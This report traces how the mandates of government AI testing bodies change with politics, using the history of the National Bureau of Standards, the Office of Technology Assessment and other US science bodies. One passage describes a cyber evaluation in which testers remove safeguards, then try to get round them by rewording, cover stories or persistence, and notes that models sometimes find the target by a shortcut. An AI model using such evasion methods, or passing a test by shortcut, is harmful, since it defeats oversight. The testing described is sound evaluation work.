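# How the mandates of government AI testing bodies are set, and how they change with politics

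## What a government AI testing body is, and what makes up its mandate

The main work of a government AI testing body is to test advanced AI models. Its staff test for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, look for weaknesses in a model's safeguards, and report to ministers, the developer or the public. They concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and often want to test a model before its release. This pre-deployment testing depends on the developer giving them access.

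Britain and the United States announced the first two government AI testing bodies in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes all three as technical government institutions with a clear remit for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. The European Union's AI Office, which opened in early 2024, evaluates models too, but it also regulates the EU's AI market. In 2024 the British body had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and about a dozen staff.

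The names of these bodies have changed so often that it is easier to call them the UK institute and the US center. Araujo and colleagues trace the UK institute back to a taskforce from April 2023. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on translating "safety" and "security" into Chinese, gives exact dates for the institute's two later names and notes that they share an acronym.

| Body | Name | From |
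|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Foundation Model Taskforce | April 2023 |
| | Frontier AI Taskforce | September 2023 |
| | AI Safety Institute (AISI) | 2 November 2023 |
| | AI Security Institute (AISI) | 14 February 2025 |
| US center | US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 |
| | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 |
| | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Autumn 2026 |

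### One evaluation, step by step

To test whether a model can break into computer networks, for example, evaluators first agree with the developer on which version of the model they will get, for how long, and whether the developer will switch off the safeguards that normally make the model refuse. They then build practice networks with known flaws and hide a string of characters in each. If the model produces the string, that is good evidence that it broke in. An easy network might take a skilled person an hour to break into, and a hard one several days.

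Next they put the model in a sealed environment, give it a command line and an instruction to find the string, and let it run. They repeat each attempt many times, because the same model can fail once and succeed on the next try. Software counts the successes. People then read the logs, because a model sometimes finds the string by a shortcut, without breaking into anything.

Then the evaluators turn the safeguards back on and try to get round them by rewording the request, inventing a cover story or persisting. They record how much effort this takes. Their report compares the success rate with those of earlier models and, where they have the data, of human experts.

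The score means little without the terms agreed at the start. If the model kept refusing, it may have scored low despite being highly capable, and a week of access will turn up less than two months would. So even the plainest technical result depends on what the body had permission to do, which is a political or contractual matter.

### The parts of a mandate

A testing body's mandate is rarely set out in one document. It consists of laws, orders, ministers' statements, budget lines, access agreements and the body's place in the government hierarchy, and each of these can change separately.

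The legal basis matters most because it determines who controls much of the rest of the mandate. Neither the UK institute nor the US center began with a statute of its own. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critical review of current AI governance, treats this as a weakness of the UK institute and adds that politicians, not technical staff, changed its scope. In the US, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the reform of the center under President Trump's direction, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), which houses the center.

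A remit usually means the risks a body covers and the functions it performs. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page sets out the current American remit, which mixes several kinds of work. The center is to evaluate models, develop guidelines, help industry write voluntary standards and take part in collaborative research. It is also to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation", which is closer to promoting an industry than to testing its products. On national security, the center focuses on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A separate clause covers backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems. The remit does not mention bias or the possibility of a model escaping human control.

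Standards work and testing inform each other. The center's draft guide on what NIST calls "uplift", roughly how much a model adds to what a person could do without it, is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Evaluators elsewhere could adopt the guide's method.

Government testing bodies have little power to demand access to AI models. The American remit provides only for voluntary agreements with developers, and Lutnick said in May 2025 that "we're not going to regulate it", as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The UK institute is in much the same position. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, attributes the institute's pre-deployment access to the trust it has built with the leading laboratories. Such trust takes years to build, and a company can withdraw it without giving a reason.

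A mandate can include the right to publish test results. Without that right, the results may only ever be read by a minister and the company whose system was tested, since governments can hold reports back and developers can insist on confidentiality as a condition of access. The reporting line also matters, because a science ministry will ask evaluators different questions than a security agency would.

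Budgets work differently in the two countries. The US Congress authorizes spending up to a set sum, then appropriates the money in a separate act, so a program can be fully authorized but have no money.

| Part of the mandate | Who can change it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Parliament or Congress; without a statute, the minister or secretary responsible | Months or years for a law; a day for an announcement |
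| Risks covered | Minister, secretary or president, within any statute | A day on paper; months to hire the specialists |
| Functions | Minister, secretary or president, within any statute | A day on paper; longer in practice |
| Access to models | Developers and the body by agreement; a legislature by compulsion | As soon as the next model; years for a law |
| Right to publish | Minister or host agency; developers through confidentiality terms | Report by report |
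| Reporting line | Minister, secretary or head of government | Usually weeks or months |
| Budget | Treasury and department in Britain; Congress in the United States, with some leeway for the host agency | Usually at the next budget round |
| Name | Minister or secretary, unless a statute fixes it | A day |

A politician who wants to change a testing body quickly will change its name and its list of risks, because both are very easy to alter. Staff and trust take longer to change, and announcements don't mention them.

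### Narrowing, broadening, renaming and displacement

A mandate can change in four ways. Narrowing removes subjects or functions from the remit, and broadening adds them. Renaming changes the body's title, whether or not its work changes. Displacement gives one of the body's functions to another body without changing the written remit, which makes it the hardest of the four to spot. For example, if an intelligence agency took over the testing of models for cyber risk, developers would send their models to that agency, but the original body's web page could stay the same.

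A testing body's name can change while its tasks stay much the same. The remit that NIST now publishes for the US center is very close to the June 2025 version. The opening clauses of the 2025 text, which SSTI reproduced, already made the center industry's "primary point of contact" and assigned it work on guidelines and voluntary agreements. The closing clauses, which ETCentric carried, already covered coordination with the defense, energy and intelligence agencies and resistance to foreign regulation. The newer version replaces "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence, probably because of an executive order that, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), replaced "artificial intelligence" with the new term across the executive branch.

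A testing body's tasks can also change while its name stays the same. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* identifies two shifts in the UK institute's mandate within 15 months, first a move from broad AI safety toward national security, then a renaming in February 2025 that made the move formal.

### Bureaucratic drift and coalitional drift

Political scientists have studied for decades why agencies end up doing things their founders did not intend. One explanation is bureaucratic drift, in which an agency departs from what its creators wanted because its staff know more about the subject than politicians do and may have aims of their own. The other is coalitional drift, in which later politicians change the agency because they want something different from it. Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*, a survey of the field, calls this "legislative drift" and cites Terry Moe (1989)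 and Kenneth Shepsle (1992), among others.

*Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, McCubbins, Noll and Weingast's 1989 sequel to their 1987 article on bureaucratic control, explains why politicians cannot simply correct an agency after it departs from the policy they passed. In its example, there are three legislators, and only the committee chair can propose bills. The chair and one colleague agree on a policy and pass it, but the agency carries out a different one, which becomes the new status quo. When the chair tries to correct this, the best bill that can now win a majority may depend on the third legislator's vote, and it will not restore the original deal. The agency's decision is even harder to reverse when a House, a Senate and a president each hold a veto, because any one of them that prefers the decision can block a correction.

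Their remedy, already the theme of the 1987 article, is to build in the control beforehand through procedural rules on evidence, the written record and who gets a hearing. The proof assumes a game played once, and they grant that repeated dealings would be more complicated.

Moe was concerned that the group that creates an agency does not own it, and that opponents may be in charge after the next election. De Figueiredo (2001), in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, lists the defenses Moe had in mind: detailed legislation, a professional staff, limits on political oversight, a location in a friendly part of government and a larger role for the courts. Opponents also influence the agency's design. Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of graduate students' notes on the 1989 chapter, describes them pressing for structures that let politicians "get at the agency" and that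 make it work badly.

Measures that limit drift by an agency's staff can worsen drift by its creators' successors, and vice versa, a tension Shepsle took up in 1992. Yearly budgets, constant reporting and directors whom a minister can dismiss help the creators control the agency, but after an election their successors inherit the same controls. Although long fixed terms and protected funding limit the successors' control, they also weaken the creators' own, as de Figueiredo notes of insulation in general. A detailed statute can restrain both staff and successors, but in AI testing, a list of risks that legislators wrote in 2023 could be out of date a few models later.

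This suggests that bureaucratic drift should be a minor problem for bodies that ministers set up by announcement, because a minister who dislikes what the evaluators are doing can correct them at once and no rival can veto the correction. It also suggests that almost nothing protects such a body from the next minister. A statute would probably protect a body more in Washington than in London, because a parliamentary majority can repeal what an earlier one passed. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) reports a view from the same literature that politicians in parliamentary systems protect a policy by other means, such as spreading its benefits widely and organizing the people who depend on it.

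The theory leaves out developers, who have no political authority over a testing body but can stop much of its work by withholding a model. Mandate drift is therefore a broader concept than either of the two classic ones. It covers any change in what a body does or is allowed to do, whoever caused it and whether or not anyone rewrote the remit.

### Technical depth, legitimacy and survival

A change in mandate can affect a testing body's work in three areas. The first is technical depth, which is how much the body's testing can reveal. It can be judged by the range of domains the body tests, the kind of access it gets, the number and skill of its staff, and whether it publishes its method in enough detail for outsiders to check. Narrowing the mandate does not have to reduce depth, since a body that drops half its domains may test the other half far better.

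A testing body's legitimacy depends on who accepts its findings and why. A developer may accept them because the tests are competent and help it fix its product, a minister may accept them because the evaluators work for the government, and an independent researcher may accept them because the method is public. The same quality can persuade one audience and put off another. Araujo and colleagues describe the early institutes' relationship with industry as productively close, but report critics' concern that this closeness might affect the institutes' impartiality. Other critics thought the institutes were too specialized and likely to neglect fairness and bias.

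Survival looks like the easiest of the three to measure, and government agencies are less durable than their reputation suggests. Lewis estimates that close to 60 percent of US agencies created since 1946 have been terminated. Agencies protected from presidential control lasted significantly longer, and electoral turnover sharply raised the termination rate. His data end in 1997 and cover American agencies of every sort, so they are only a rough guide to the prospects of a small testing unit.

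Whether a body still exists is also a crude test of whether its work continues. Lewis notes that the US Information Agency and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency lost their separate identities in 1999, when the State Department absorbed their functions, so the work continued without them. Displacement is the opposite case, in which the organization survives but its work does not. Existence, budget and function therefore need separate checks, and sometimes the tools do as well. The UK institute has released Inspect, its evaluation software, as open source. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* counts that as a partial safeguard because anyone could keep using Inspect if the institute closed, although they would still lack the authority to act on what they found.

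## The National Bureau of Standards, 1953 to 2011: a testing agency attacked, then broadened

NIST, which houses the US center, was called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988. Its main job under a 1901 act was to keep the country's standards of length, mass and other quantities and to calibrate instruments against them. It also tested products for other government agencies. Testing for regulators cost about $25,000 a year in the early 1950s, or 0.05 percent of the Bureau's spending, according to *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of NIST's official history. In 1953 a dispute over this testing led the Commerce Secretary to force out the Bureau's director.

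The Bureau supplied technical findings to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, and the Post Office, which polices mail fraud, but it had no regulatory powers of its own. Its policy was not to endorse or condemn any brand, and it avoided naming brands in public.

### A powder for dead batteries

Battery AD-X2 was a powder for reviving worn-out car batteries, made by Jess Ritchie, a self-taught engineer and former bulldozer operator in Oakland, California. When a lead-acid battery is left discharged for a long time, the fine crystals of lead sulfate on its plates grow into a hard mass that acid can barely penetrate, and the battery will hardly take a charge. Ritchie claimed that his powder prevented and reversed this. Chemists at the National Bureau of Standards found that it was a mixture of magnesium and sodium sulfates, better known as Epsom and Glauber's salts.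 According to the Bureau's *Report on Battery Additives* (1953), its scientists had investigated more than 100 materials of this kind over 30 years.

A slow recharge will revive many of these batteries without any powder, so a satisfied customer is weak evidence that the powder works unless someone has also given similar batteries the same treatment without it. The Bureau's tests included that comparison, which Ritchie's testimonials lacked. But the Bureau was trying to prove that the powder had no effect, and Ritchie could ask for a different test each time the powder failed one.

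The Bureau also broke its own rule in 1950. Ritchie was telling customers that the Bureau had never tested AD-X2, so its director, Edward Condon, let the National Better Business Bureau, a private body, announce that the government had tested the powder and found that it did no good. The official history calls this a departure from long-standing policy but also concludes that the Bureau did everything in accordance with its policy, and the two claims are hard to reconcile. Ritchie's sales rose sharply at first because several magazines sided with the small manufacturer. After the Bureau published its full results in January 1951, his sales fell from $75,000 in the first quarter to $40,000 in the last. His distributors wrote to their senators, and 28 senators wrote to the Bureau in the second half of the year.

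### The test of June 1952

Allen Astin took over from Condon as acting director in the autumn of 1951. He hoped that a test following Ritchie's own procedure would settle the matter. Ritchie's "suicide test" used 21 batteries: ten with the powder, ten without and one for comparison. The treated and untreated groups were charged on separate circuits, so any difference between the circuits could have been mistaken for an effect of the powder.

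Astin's letter of 23 May 1952, reproduced in the appendices to the *Report on Battery Additives*, set out a stricter design. The Bureau would regroup the cells of 21 batteries into 42 six-volt units, and its statisticians would randomly pick half the cells for treatment. Each charging circuit would carry equal numbers of treated and untreated cells, and only Astin would know which were which. A panel that included Ritchie would then rate the plates blind. If the tests did not show that the product was useful, Astin expected Ritchie to concede that nobody had been able to demonstrate its value. In reply, Ritchie described a compromise in which 20 units would follow his arrangement and 20 the Bureau's.

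They also disagreed about when to add water. Ritchie wanted the testers to replace some acid with water whenever the electrolyte's specific gravity (its density relative to water) rose above 1.280. The powder raised the density slightly, so under this rule the treated batteries might have received extra water while the others did not. A few days before the test, Astin thought they had agreed on a limit of 1.325, with the same adjustment for every cell on a line, but nobody wrote it down.

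In July the Bureau reported that the powder had no beneficial effect. The panel had been unable to tell treated plates from untreated ones. Ritchie called the change to the water rule "a ruinous deviation" and listed nine others. Eleven Bureau staff members tested the powder on 126 batteries with 378 cells between March 1952 and May 1953, but this did not change Ritchie's mind.

The staff of the Senate's small business committee then turned to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In December 1952 they announced in a press release that MIT's tests supported the manufacturer. The release included commentary by Keith Laidler, a chemist Ritchie had hired as a consultant, but left out a remark by James Beattie of the MIT team that he could not connect the effects with any benefit in normal use. When the Bureau repeated the work, it could confirm only one of eight findings, that treated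 cells gave off smaller bubbles while charging. This happened only at slow charging rates in acid far weaker than a working battery normally contains.

### Astin's removal and return

On 24 February 1953, five weeks into Dwight Eisenhower's presidency, the Post Office began marking Ritchie's mail "Fraudulent" and returning it. Eisenhower's Commerce Secretary, Sinclair Weeks, wanted to show support for small business and had chaired the board of a company that used AD-X2 and liked it, according to Martin (2025), a historian of science writing in Physics Today. Weeks pressed the postmaster general, who suspended the order after three days.

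Craig Sheaffer, the assistant secretary who oversaw the Bureau, was a former pen manufacturer. On 4 March he stopped it from giving out information on battery additives, and on 24 March he asked Astin to resign. This was legal because the president could dismiss the director at will, though no earlier administration had done it. The department took both steps without changing the statute that set out the Bureau's functions. Weeks told senators that the Bureau had not been "sufficiently objective" because it ignored "the play of the market place".

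Martin recounts that dozens of scientific organizations censured the firing. As many as 400 of the Bureau's staff threatened to quit. Feeling was especially strong in the weapons divisions, whose head warned that losing staff would endanger the guided missile program. Weeks also needed scientists' help with the outside inquiry he had promised into the battery tests, and Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences, would not organize one unless Astin stayed on in the meantime. On 17 April, the day before the resignation was due to take effect, Weeks agreed to let Astin stay for the time being. *In AD-X2 Controversy, Allen Astin and APS Defend Federal Science* (APS News, 2024) describes Astin addressing some 500 physicists two weeks later on the Bureau's core values. In August Weeks reinstated him permanently.

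The science persuaded fewer people in Washington. Time's *How many trace elements can dance on an electrode?* reported that at Senate hearings in June the committee's chairman, Edward Thye, pointed to a stack of Ritchie's orders and said, "That means more to me." Thye could not believe that so many businessmen were fools. Astin replied that a fleet owner's experience would count if he treated half his batteries, used them all the same way and checked them every month.

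In October the Academy's committee called the Bureau's tests "excellent" and AD-X2 "without merit", and advised against further testing, according to Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS*. The Bureau continued a small trial that the committee had requested. It treated three of six battery cells in its own power supply with the powder and returned all six to service. After ten and a half years, the treated cells had 3.5 percent of the capacity of the others. Six cells are too few to prove that the powder did harm, but the result does not support Ritchie's claims.

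The Post Office nonetheless canceled its order against Ritchie in August 1953. At the Federal Trade Commission, a hearing examiner decided after 103 sessions that the users' testimony balanced the scientific evidence, and the commission dismissed the complaint in 1956. Martin concludes that Astin's side won a political and institutional victory that did not depend on the strength of its factual claims. The dates support this, since Weeks reinstated Astin two months before the Academy's committee gave its verdict on the tests.

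### A narrower Bureau

Weeks had also asked for a review of the Bureau's whole program. Mervin Kelly, president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, led the review, and its ten recommendations changed the Bureau far more than the battery report did. The Korean War had turned the Bureau largely into a military contractor. In fiscal 1953 it received $7.4 million from Congress for its own work and $40.1 million from other agencies, nearly all of that from the military and the Atomic Energy Commission, according to NIST's *Divestiture and Reaffirmation, 1950-1957*.

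On 27 September 1953 the Bureau gave the Army and Navy four divisions that worked on guided missiles and on proximity fuzes for shells. *NBS Loses Four Divisions* (Physics Today, 1953) reports that these divisions accounted for more than half of the Bureau's budget and had about 1,600 staff. The official history gives the number of staff as 2,000. The lower figure probably leaves out the 400 people at the missile laboratory in California. Most of the staff stayed at the same sites under new management, so the work continued outside the Bureau.

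The committee also wanted less routine testing, and it split responsibility for tests of commercial products to keep the Bureau out of political fights. The secretary would share control of policy and procedure, while the director kept the technical side. The Bureau eventually stopped testing commercial products. The Academy had judged those tests excellent, and they were the Bureau's closest work to what an AI testing body does now, which is to examine a company's product and report findings that can hurt its sales.

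The narrower Bureau's finances recovered slowly. Its direct appropriation had been shrinking since 1950 and fell to $5.7 million in fiscal 1954, partly because congressmen assumed it could always get money from the Navy. With the weapons work gone and Kelly testifying on its behalf, it had $12 million for its own work by fiscal 1958. Some of the increase came from a 1956 law that let it keep the fees it charged for calibrations and standard samples. Total staff fell from 4,781 to 3,200 over the same period.

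Repeatable measurement helped protect the Bureau, though mostly indirectly. Its scientists could rerun MIT's experiments and show where the effects disappeared. This convinced few senators, but it did convince other scientists, who then used their influence. A committee of outside scientists, required by the Bureau's statute, already reviewed its work every year and reported to the secretary. The committee unanimously urged Weeks to keep Astin, although, according to Martin, not all its members had admired him at first and some had considered using the dispute to replace him. After 1953, scientific and engineering societies added yearly reviews of the individual divisions.

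It also helped that manufacturers relied on the Bureau's calibrations and that the armed forces needed its weapons staff, whose threats to leave gave Weeks a practical reason to back down. The Bureau lost that weapons work a few months later. Astin was also unusually hard to attack. Congressional investigators had hounded Condon, his outspokenly liberal predecessor, over alleged communist sympathies until he left in 1951, and Martin suggests that the affair might have gone differently under another director.

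### The 1988 act and the Advanced Technology Program

The next large change broadened the Bureau's remit. In 1988, amid worry about Japanese competition, Congress passed the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act, which President Reagan signed on 23 August. The act renamed the Bureau the National Institute of Standards and Technology and required it to help American industry develop and commercialize technology. The measurement laboratories kept their functions. Ernest Ambler, director since 1975 according to NIST's *A Durable Director*, stayed until 1989.

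The act created two programs that helped companies directly. One, later called the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, set up regional centers to advise small manufacturers. The other, the Advanced Technology Program, shared the cost of risky research that private investors were reluctant to fund. Companies proposed projects, and reviewers judged both the science and the business plan. A single company could receive up to $2 million over three years if it paid its own overheads, while a joint venture could run for five years but had to cover more than half the cost.

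Congress gave the program $10 million for fiscal 1990. President Clinton made it a centerpiece of his technology policy, and its funding grew to about $431 million for fiscal 1995, well above the budget of the measurement laboratories. Republicans then won control of Congress, took back about $90 million of that, and tried to abolish the program. Clinton vetoed a spending bill that would have ended it, and it survived at roughly half its peak funding.

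Opponents called the program corporate welfare and objected that officials were picking winners, some of them very large companies. Supporters answered that early research often benefits firms other than the one that pays for it, so the market supplies too little. In 1996 the General Accounting Office, which audits for Congress, reported that about half of the applicants who narrowly missed an award had continued their projects anyway. This suggests that some of the money paid for research that would have happened without it, but that much of the money did not. The National Research Council judged the program effective in 2001.

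President George W. Bush's administration first tried to reform the Advanced Technology Program and then repeatedly asked Congress to close it. In 2007 the America COMPETES Act replaced it with the Technology Innovation Program, which excluded large companies from funding and concentrated on "critical national needs". The new program received about $45 million for fiscal 2011 and nothing for 2012, so NIST shut it down even though its authorizing statute was still in force.

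### Did the technical core outlast the politics?

The laboratories kept operating throughout, and their budget grew. In 2006 the same administration that wanted to end the Advanced Technology Program proposed doubling federal funding over ten years for NIST's core research and two other science agencies. This may suggest that an agency's technical work lasts longer than the political tasks governments give it.

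The Manufacturing Extension Partnership is a problem for that theory. It came from the same act, had just as little to do with measurement and faced some of the same opponents, yet it was still running after both subsidy programs had closed. By then it had centers in every state, so almost every member of Congress had constituents who used it. The Advanced Technology Program funded a limited number of applicants and disappointed the rest. Who benefited and where they lived may explain the two programs' different fates better than how technical each program was.

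The Bureau's product testing was technical work of a high standard, but the Bureau dropped it because the findings made enemies. Calibration seldom makes enemies, because a manufacturer who sends in a gauge wants to know its error, and the manufacturer's competitors can buy the same service.

The laboratories could therefore have survived because industry depended on them, even if Washington had no special respect for science. Companies that trade parts need their measurements to agree, and no single company has much reason to pay for a national reference that its rivals can also use. The laboratories also had decades of equipment and expertise that would have been expensive to rebuild, while closing a grant program mostly meant making no new awards. There is no way to separate these explanations with only one agency as evidence.

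## Four American science bodies after the 1994 election: closed, absorbed, renamed or restricted

In November 1994 Republicans won both houses of Congress for the first time in 40 years, and in January 1995 they took control promising a smaller government. Over the next two years they targeted several small science bodies, which shows how bodies with different structures fared under the same pressure. The Office of Technology Assessment closed, and the National Biological Survey became part of a larger agency. The Agency for Health Care Policy and Research lost funding, gave up its most contentious job and eventually had part of its name removed. The injury center at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) kept its name but almost stopped studying guns.

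Bill Clinton, a Democrat, was president throughout. His power to veto spending bills gave some protection to the three bodies in the executive branch. The fourth, the Office of Technology Assessment, belonged to Congress.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment by statute in 1972 because its members no longer wanted to rely on the president's experts. The act directed the office to provide "early indications" of the good and bad effects of new technology, a mandate broad enough to cover both missile defense and health care. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed the office. Only the board, committee chairs, or the director after consulting the board could start a study. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the office produced about 750 assessments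 and other papers. The act barred it from running laboratories or test facilities, so it relied on its own analysts, contractors and panels of outside experts. Its reports set out options without recommending one.

The office took most of a decade to win the trust of both parties. By 1977 its first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking it over, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026). Board members also had their own aides working inside the office. The board then stopped hiring staff and choosing advisory panels, and John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, tried to keep out of partisan fights.

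In 1984 the Pentagon asked the office to withdraw a paper skeptical of President Reagan's missile defense plan, and the office refused. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some of the office's staff of setting out to discredit the plan. Three outside analysts reviewed and backed the paper, but Gibbons had picked them, and Heritage considered them hostile to missile defense too. The dispute did only limited damage. In 1991 a joint project of the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the more liberal Brookings Institution found the office "highly credible" with both parties, according to Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019).

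A more common complaint was that the office was slow. Its studies could take 18 months or more, and some came out after Congress had made the decision they were meant to inform. Critics also said other congressional agencies could do the same work.

By 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment had 190 employees and a budget of $21.97 million, according to the American Institute of Physics in *On the Edge* (1995). Republican leaders wanted to cut $200 million from the $2.4 billion that Congress spent on itself, and closing the office would save about a tenth of the $200 million. Congressional Quarterly called it "an easy kill" because it had no large constituency to defend it.

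The House nearly saved the Office of Technology Assessment. In June 1995 Amo Houghton, a Republican on the office's board, proposed giving it $15 million and moving it into the Congressional Research Service. The House accepted Houghton's wording by 228 votes to 201, then rejected the amended proposal by 214 to 213. Democrats protested that the chair had ignored two of their members who were trying to vote. Republican leaders agreed to repeat the vote the next day, and the proposal passed by 220 to 204, according to AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995).

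In July the Senate rejected a similar rescue by 54 to 45. AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA* (1995) predicted that Clinton would not fight Congress over its own internal affairs. The Congressional Record shows that House and Senate negotiators then agreed to close OTA, with $6,115,000 for an "orderly shutdown".

Congress could have kept the Office of Technology Assessment open and stayed within its budget. Vic Fazio, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee, pointed out that the bill was $26 million below its spending limit, more than the office cost. Perceived bias also does not explain the closure well, because Ron Packard, the Republican who argued for closure in the House, said the office had done "a good job" and objected mainly to duplication.

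The Federation of American Scientists attributes the office's closure to a lack of demand, because too few members of Congress ever used it. Bruce Bimber, a political scientist cited by Cato Unbound, adds that the office was less integrated into the work of Congress than its sister agencies. Because it was neutral, it had few enemies, but few people would miss it. The votes fit this explanation fairly well, since 220 members were willing to keep the office but its supporters could not protect it in the final negotiations. However, the federation wants Congress to create a new office, so it has some reason to prefer an explanation that better design could fix.

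Congress never repealed the 1972 act that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so it could reopen the office by funding it and appointing a new board. In 2019 the House voted to give it $6 million, but the final law left the money out. Part of the office's work went to the Government Accountability Office, which published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. The old office had published about 50 documents a year, although many of those were shorter papers.

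On 29 October 2026 five representatives from both parties introduced a bill to replace the Office of Technology Assessment with a Congressional Office of Technology. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026) describes the 1995 closure as the loss of unbiased advice just as the digital age began. The bill addresses two of the old complaints about the office by requiring answers within two weeks and coordination with the other congressional agencies. It specifies no funding, according to Will's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (2026).

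### The National Biological Survey

Interior Secretary Bruce Babbitt created the National Biological Survey in autumn 1993 without a new law. *Secretary's Authority for Creating the National Biological Survey*, a memo by the department's chief lawyer, John Leshy, contains the legal reasoning. A 1950 reorganization plan with the force of statute gave the secretary the functions of the department's bureaus and let him reassign those functions. Babbitt moved biological research from seven bureaus to the new one. He could not move the National Wetlands Inventory, because a later statute required the Fish and Wildlife Service to run it.

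Babbitt wanted to separate research on wildlife from the regulation of land. The Survey studied migratory birds, fisheries and endangered species, and had no power to tell landowners what to do. Its opponents, many of them from western states, thought its findings would lead to more regulation anyway. Landowners could reasonably worry, since finding a rare species on their land can restrict what they build.

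Babbitt still needed Congress to fund the Survey fully, as Reason's *Environment* pointed out at the time. In October 1993 the House passed a bill to put the Survey into statute. Opponents called it an invasion of private property and objected to letting unpaid volunteers catalog plants and animals, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *National Biological Survey and “Takings”*. The bill never became law. In June 1994 Wayne Allard, a Colorado Republican, tried to remove the Survey's $167 million, but the House rejected his proposal by 255 to 169, according to the League's *A New Biological Survey* (1994). A year later the Survey was doing much the same work, but the 1994 election had changed the coalition in control of Congress, an example of coalitional drift.

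On 5 January 1995, the day after the new Congress first met, the Survey became the National Biological Service. The official explanation, which *Conservation Landmarks* repeats, was that the new name described its mission more accurately. The timing suggests that Babbitt also wanted to drop the word "survey", which made people think of government scientists walking across their land. The Service promised not to force its way onto private property, and in its 1995 mission statement it disclaimed any role in regulation or advocacy.

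None of this satisfied its opponents. The Los Angeles Times' *Ideology--Science Collision* (1995) reported that the Republicans' "Contract with America" promised to abolish both the Service and the much older US Geological Survey. The newspaper suspected that they mainly wanted to punish Babbitt and Clinton for bypassing Congress. The Service then had about 1,950 employees and a $170 million budget, and Congress soon took back $14.5 million.

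Unlike the Office of Technology Assessment, the Service had supporters outside Washington. The Spokesman-Review's *Groups Lobby To Save Biological Service* described scientists, bird-watchers and gardeners lobbying Congress. They called the House appropriations chairman's office "nonstop", according to one of his aides.

Ralph Regula, the Republican in charge of the Interior Department's spending bill, found a way to satisfy both sides. He told the House in September 1995 that the Service "has been eliminated", then explained that the US Geological Survey would continue the Service's core research with 15 percent less money (Congressional Record, 1995). He praised the Geological Survey as unbiased and independent of regulators, although his party had recently promised to abolish it. Clinton vetoed the bill in December over other provisions, but a later spending law made the transfer. That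 law also required the National Academy of Sciences to review the Geological Survey's resource research every five years, and this requirement became part of the U.S. Code under the title *Report on resource research activities*.

Almost 1,600 employees moved to the Geological Survey on 1 October 1996. Fenn (2004), in *The Day the Biologists Came to Stay*, judges the merger a success, but he is not a neutral source because he went on to lead the biology division. He does describe a real change in the work, from small studies of particular sites to research on whole landscapes. The land managers who had relied on the smaller studies may have liked this change less than he did.

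The division became the Ecosystems Mission Area in 2010. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed ending most of its funding, so joining an established agency did not protect the research permanently. But the move let the research continue for another three decades, separate from regulators as Babbitt had wanted.

### The Agency for Health Care Policy and Research

Congress created the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research in a budget law in December 1989. The agency paid for research into which medical treatments work and assembled panels of experts to write guidelines for doctors. Politicians in both parties hoped that better evidence would improve care and reduce spending, particularly by Medicare, the public insurance program for older people. But people earned money from the treatments the agency questioned, and in 1993 eye surgeons' societies attacked one of its large studies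 of cataract surgery.

Its fourteenth guideline, *Acute Lower Back Problems in Adults* (1994), came out a month after the election and covered adults who had had symptoms for less than three months. The panel found little evidence for surgery as a first treatment and advised doctors and patients to try other options first. Most such patients improve within weeks, so many who recover after early surgery would have recovered without it. Revived car batteries had posed the same problem of comparison for the Bureau of Standards.

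Back surgeons feared that Medicare would use the guideline to limit payments. Their professional body, the North American Spine Society, tried to discredit the agency, and an association of back surgeons campaigned to end its funding, according to a 2003 Health Affairs article quoted in The New Republic's *The North American Spine Society Has A Track Record*. Neurosurgeons complained that the panel had exceeded its expertise on surgery.

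Richard Deyo, a doctor on the panel, defended its approach as reasonable but accepted that the guideline was already out of date. He described the Spine Society's surgeons as practicing "a particularly aggressive form of back surgery". His remarks appeared in Dynamic Chiropractic, a trade paper for chiropractors, who compete with surgeons for the same patients.

The Republican majority considered abolishing the agency but instead cut its budget from about $160 million to about $125 million for fiscal 1996. The cut was about a fifth, though Dynamic Chiropractic reported it as half. According to Dynamic Chiropractic, the agency announced in April 1996 that it would stop developing guidelines.

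The agency kept the research that guidelines depend on. From 1997 it paid universities and other institutions to act as evidence-based practice centers, which searched for every relevant study on a treatment, judged the quality of each one and summarized their combined findings. Medical societies and insurers could use the summaries to write their own guidelines. The technical work was much the same, but surgeons who disliked the resulting advice would now have to dispute it with another medical society instead of the agency.

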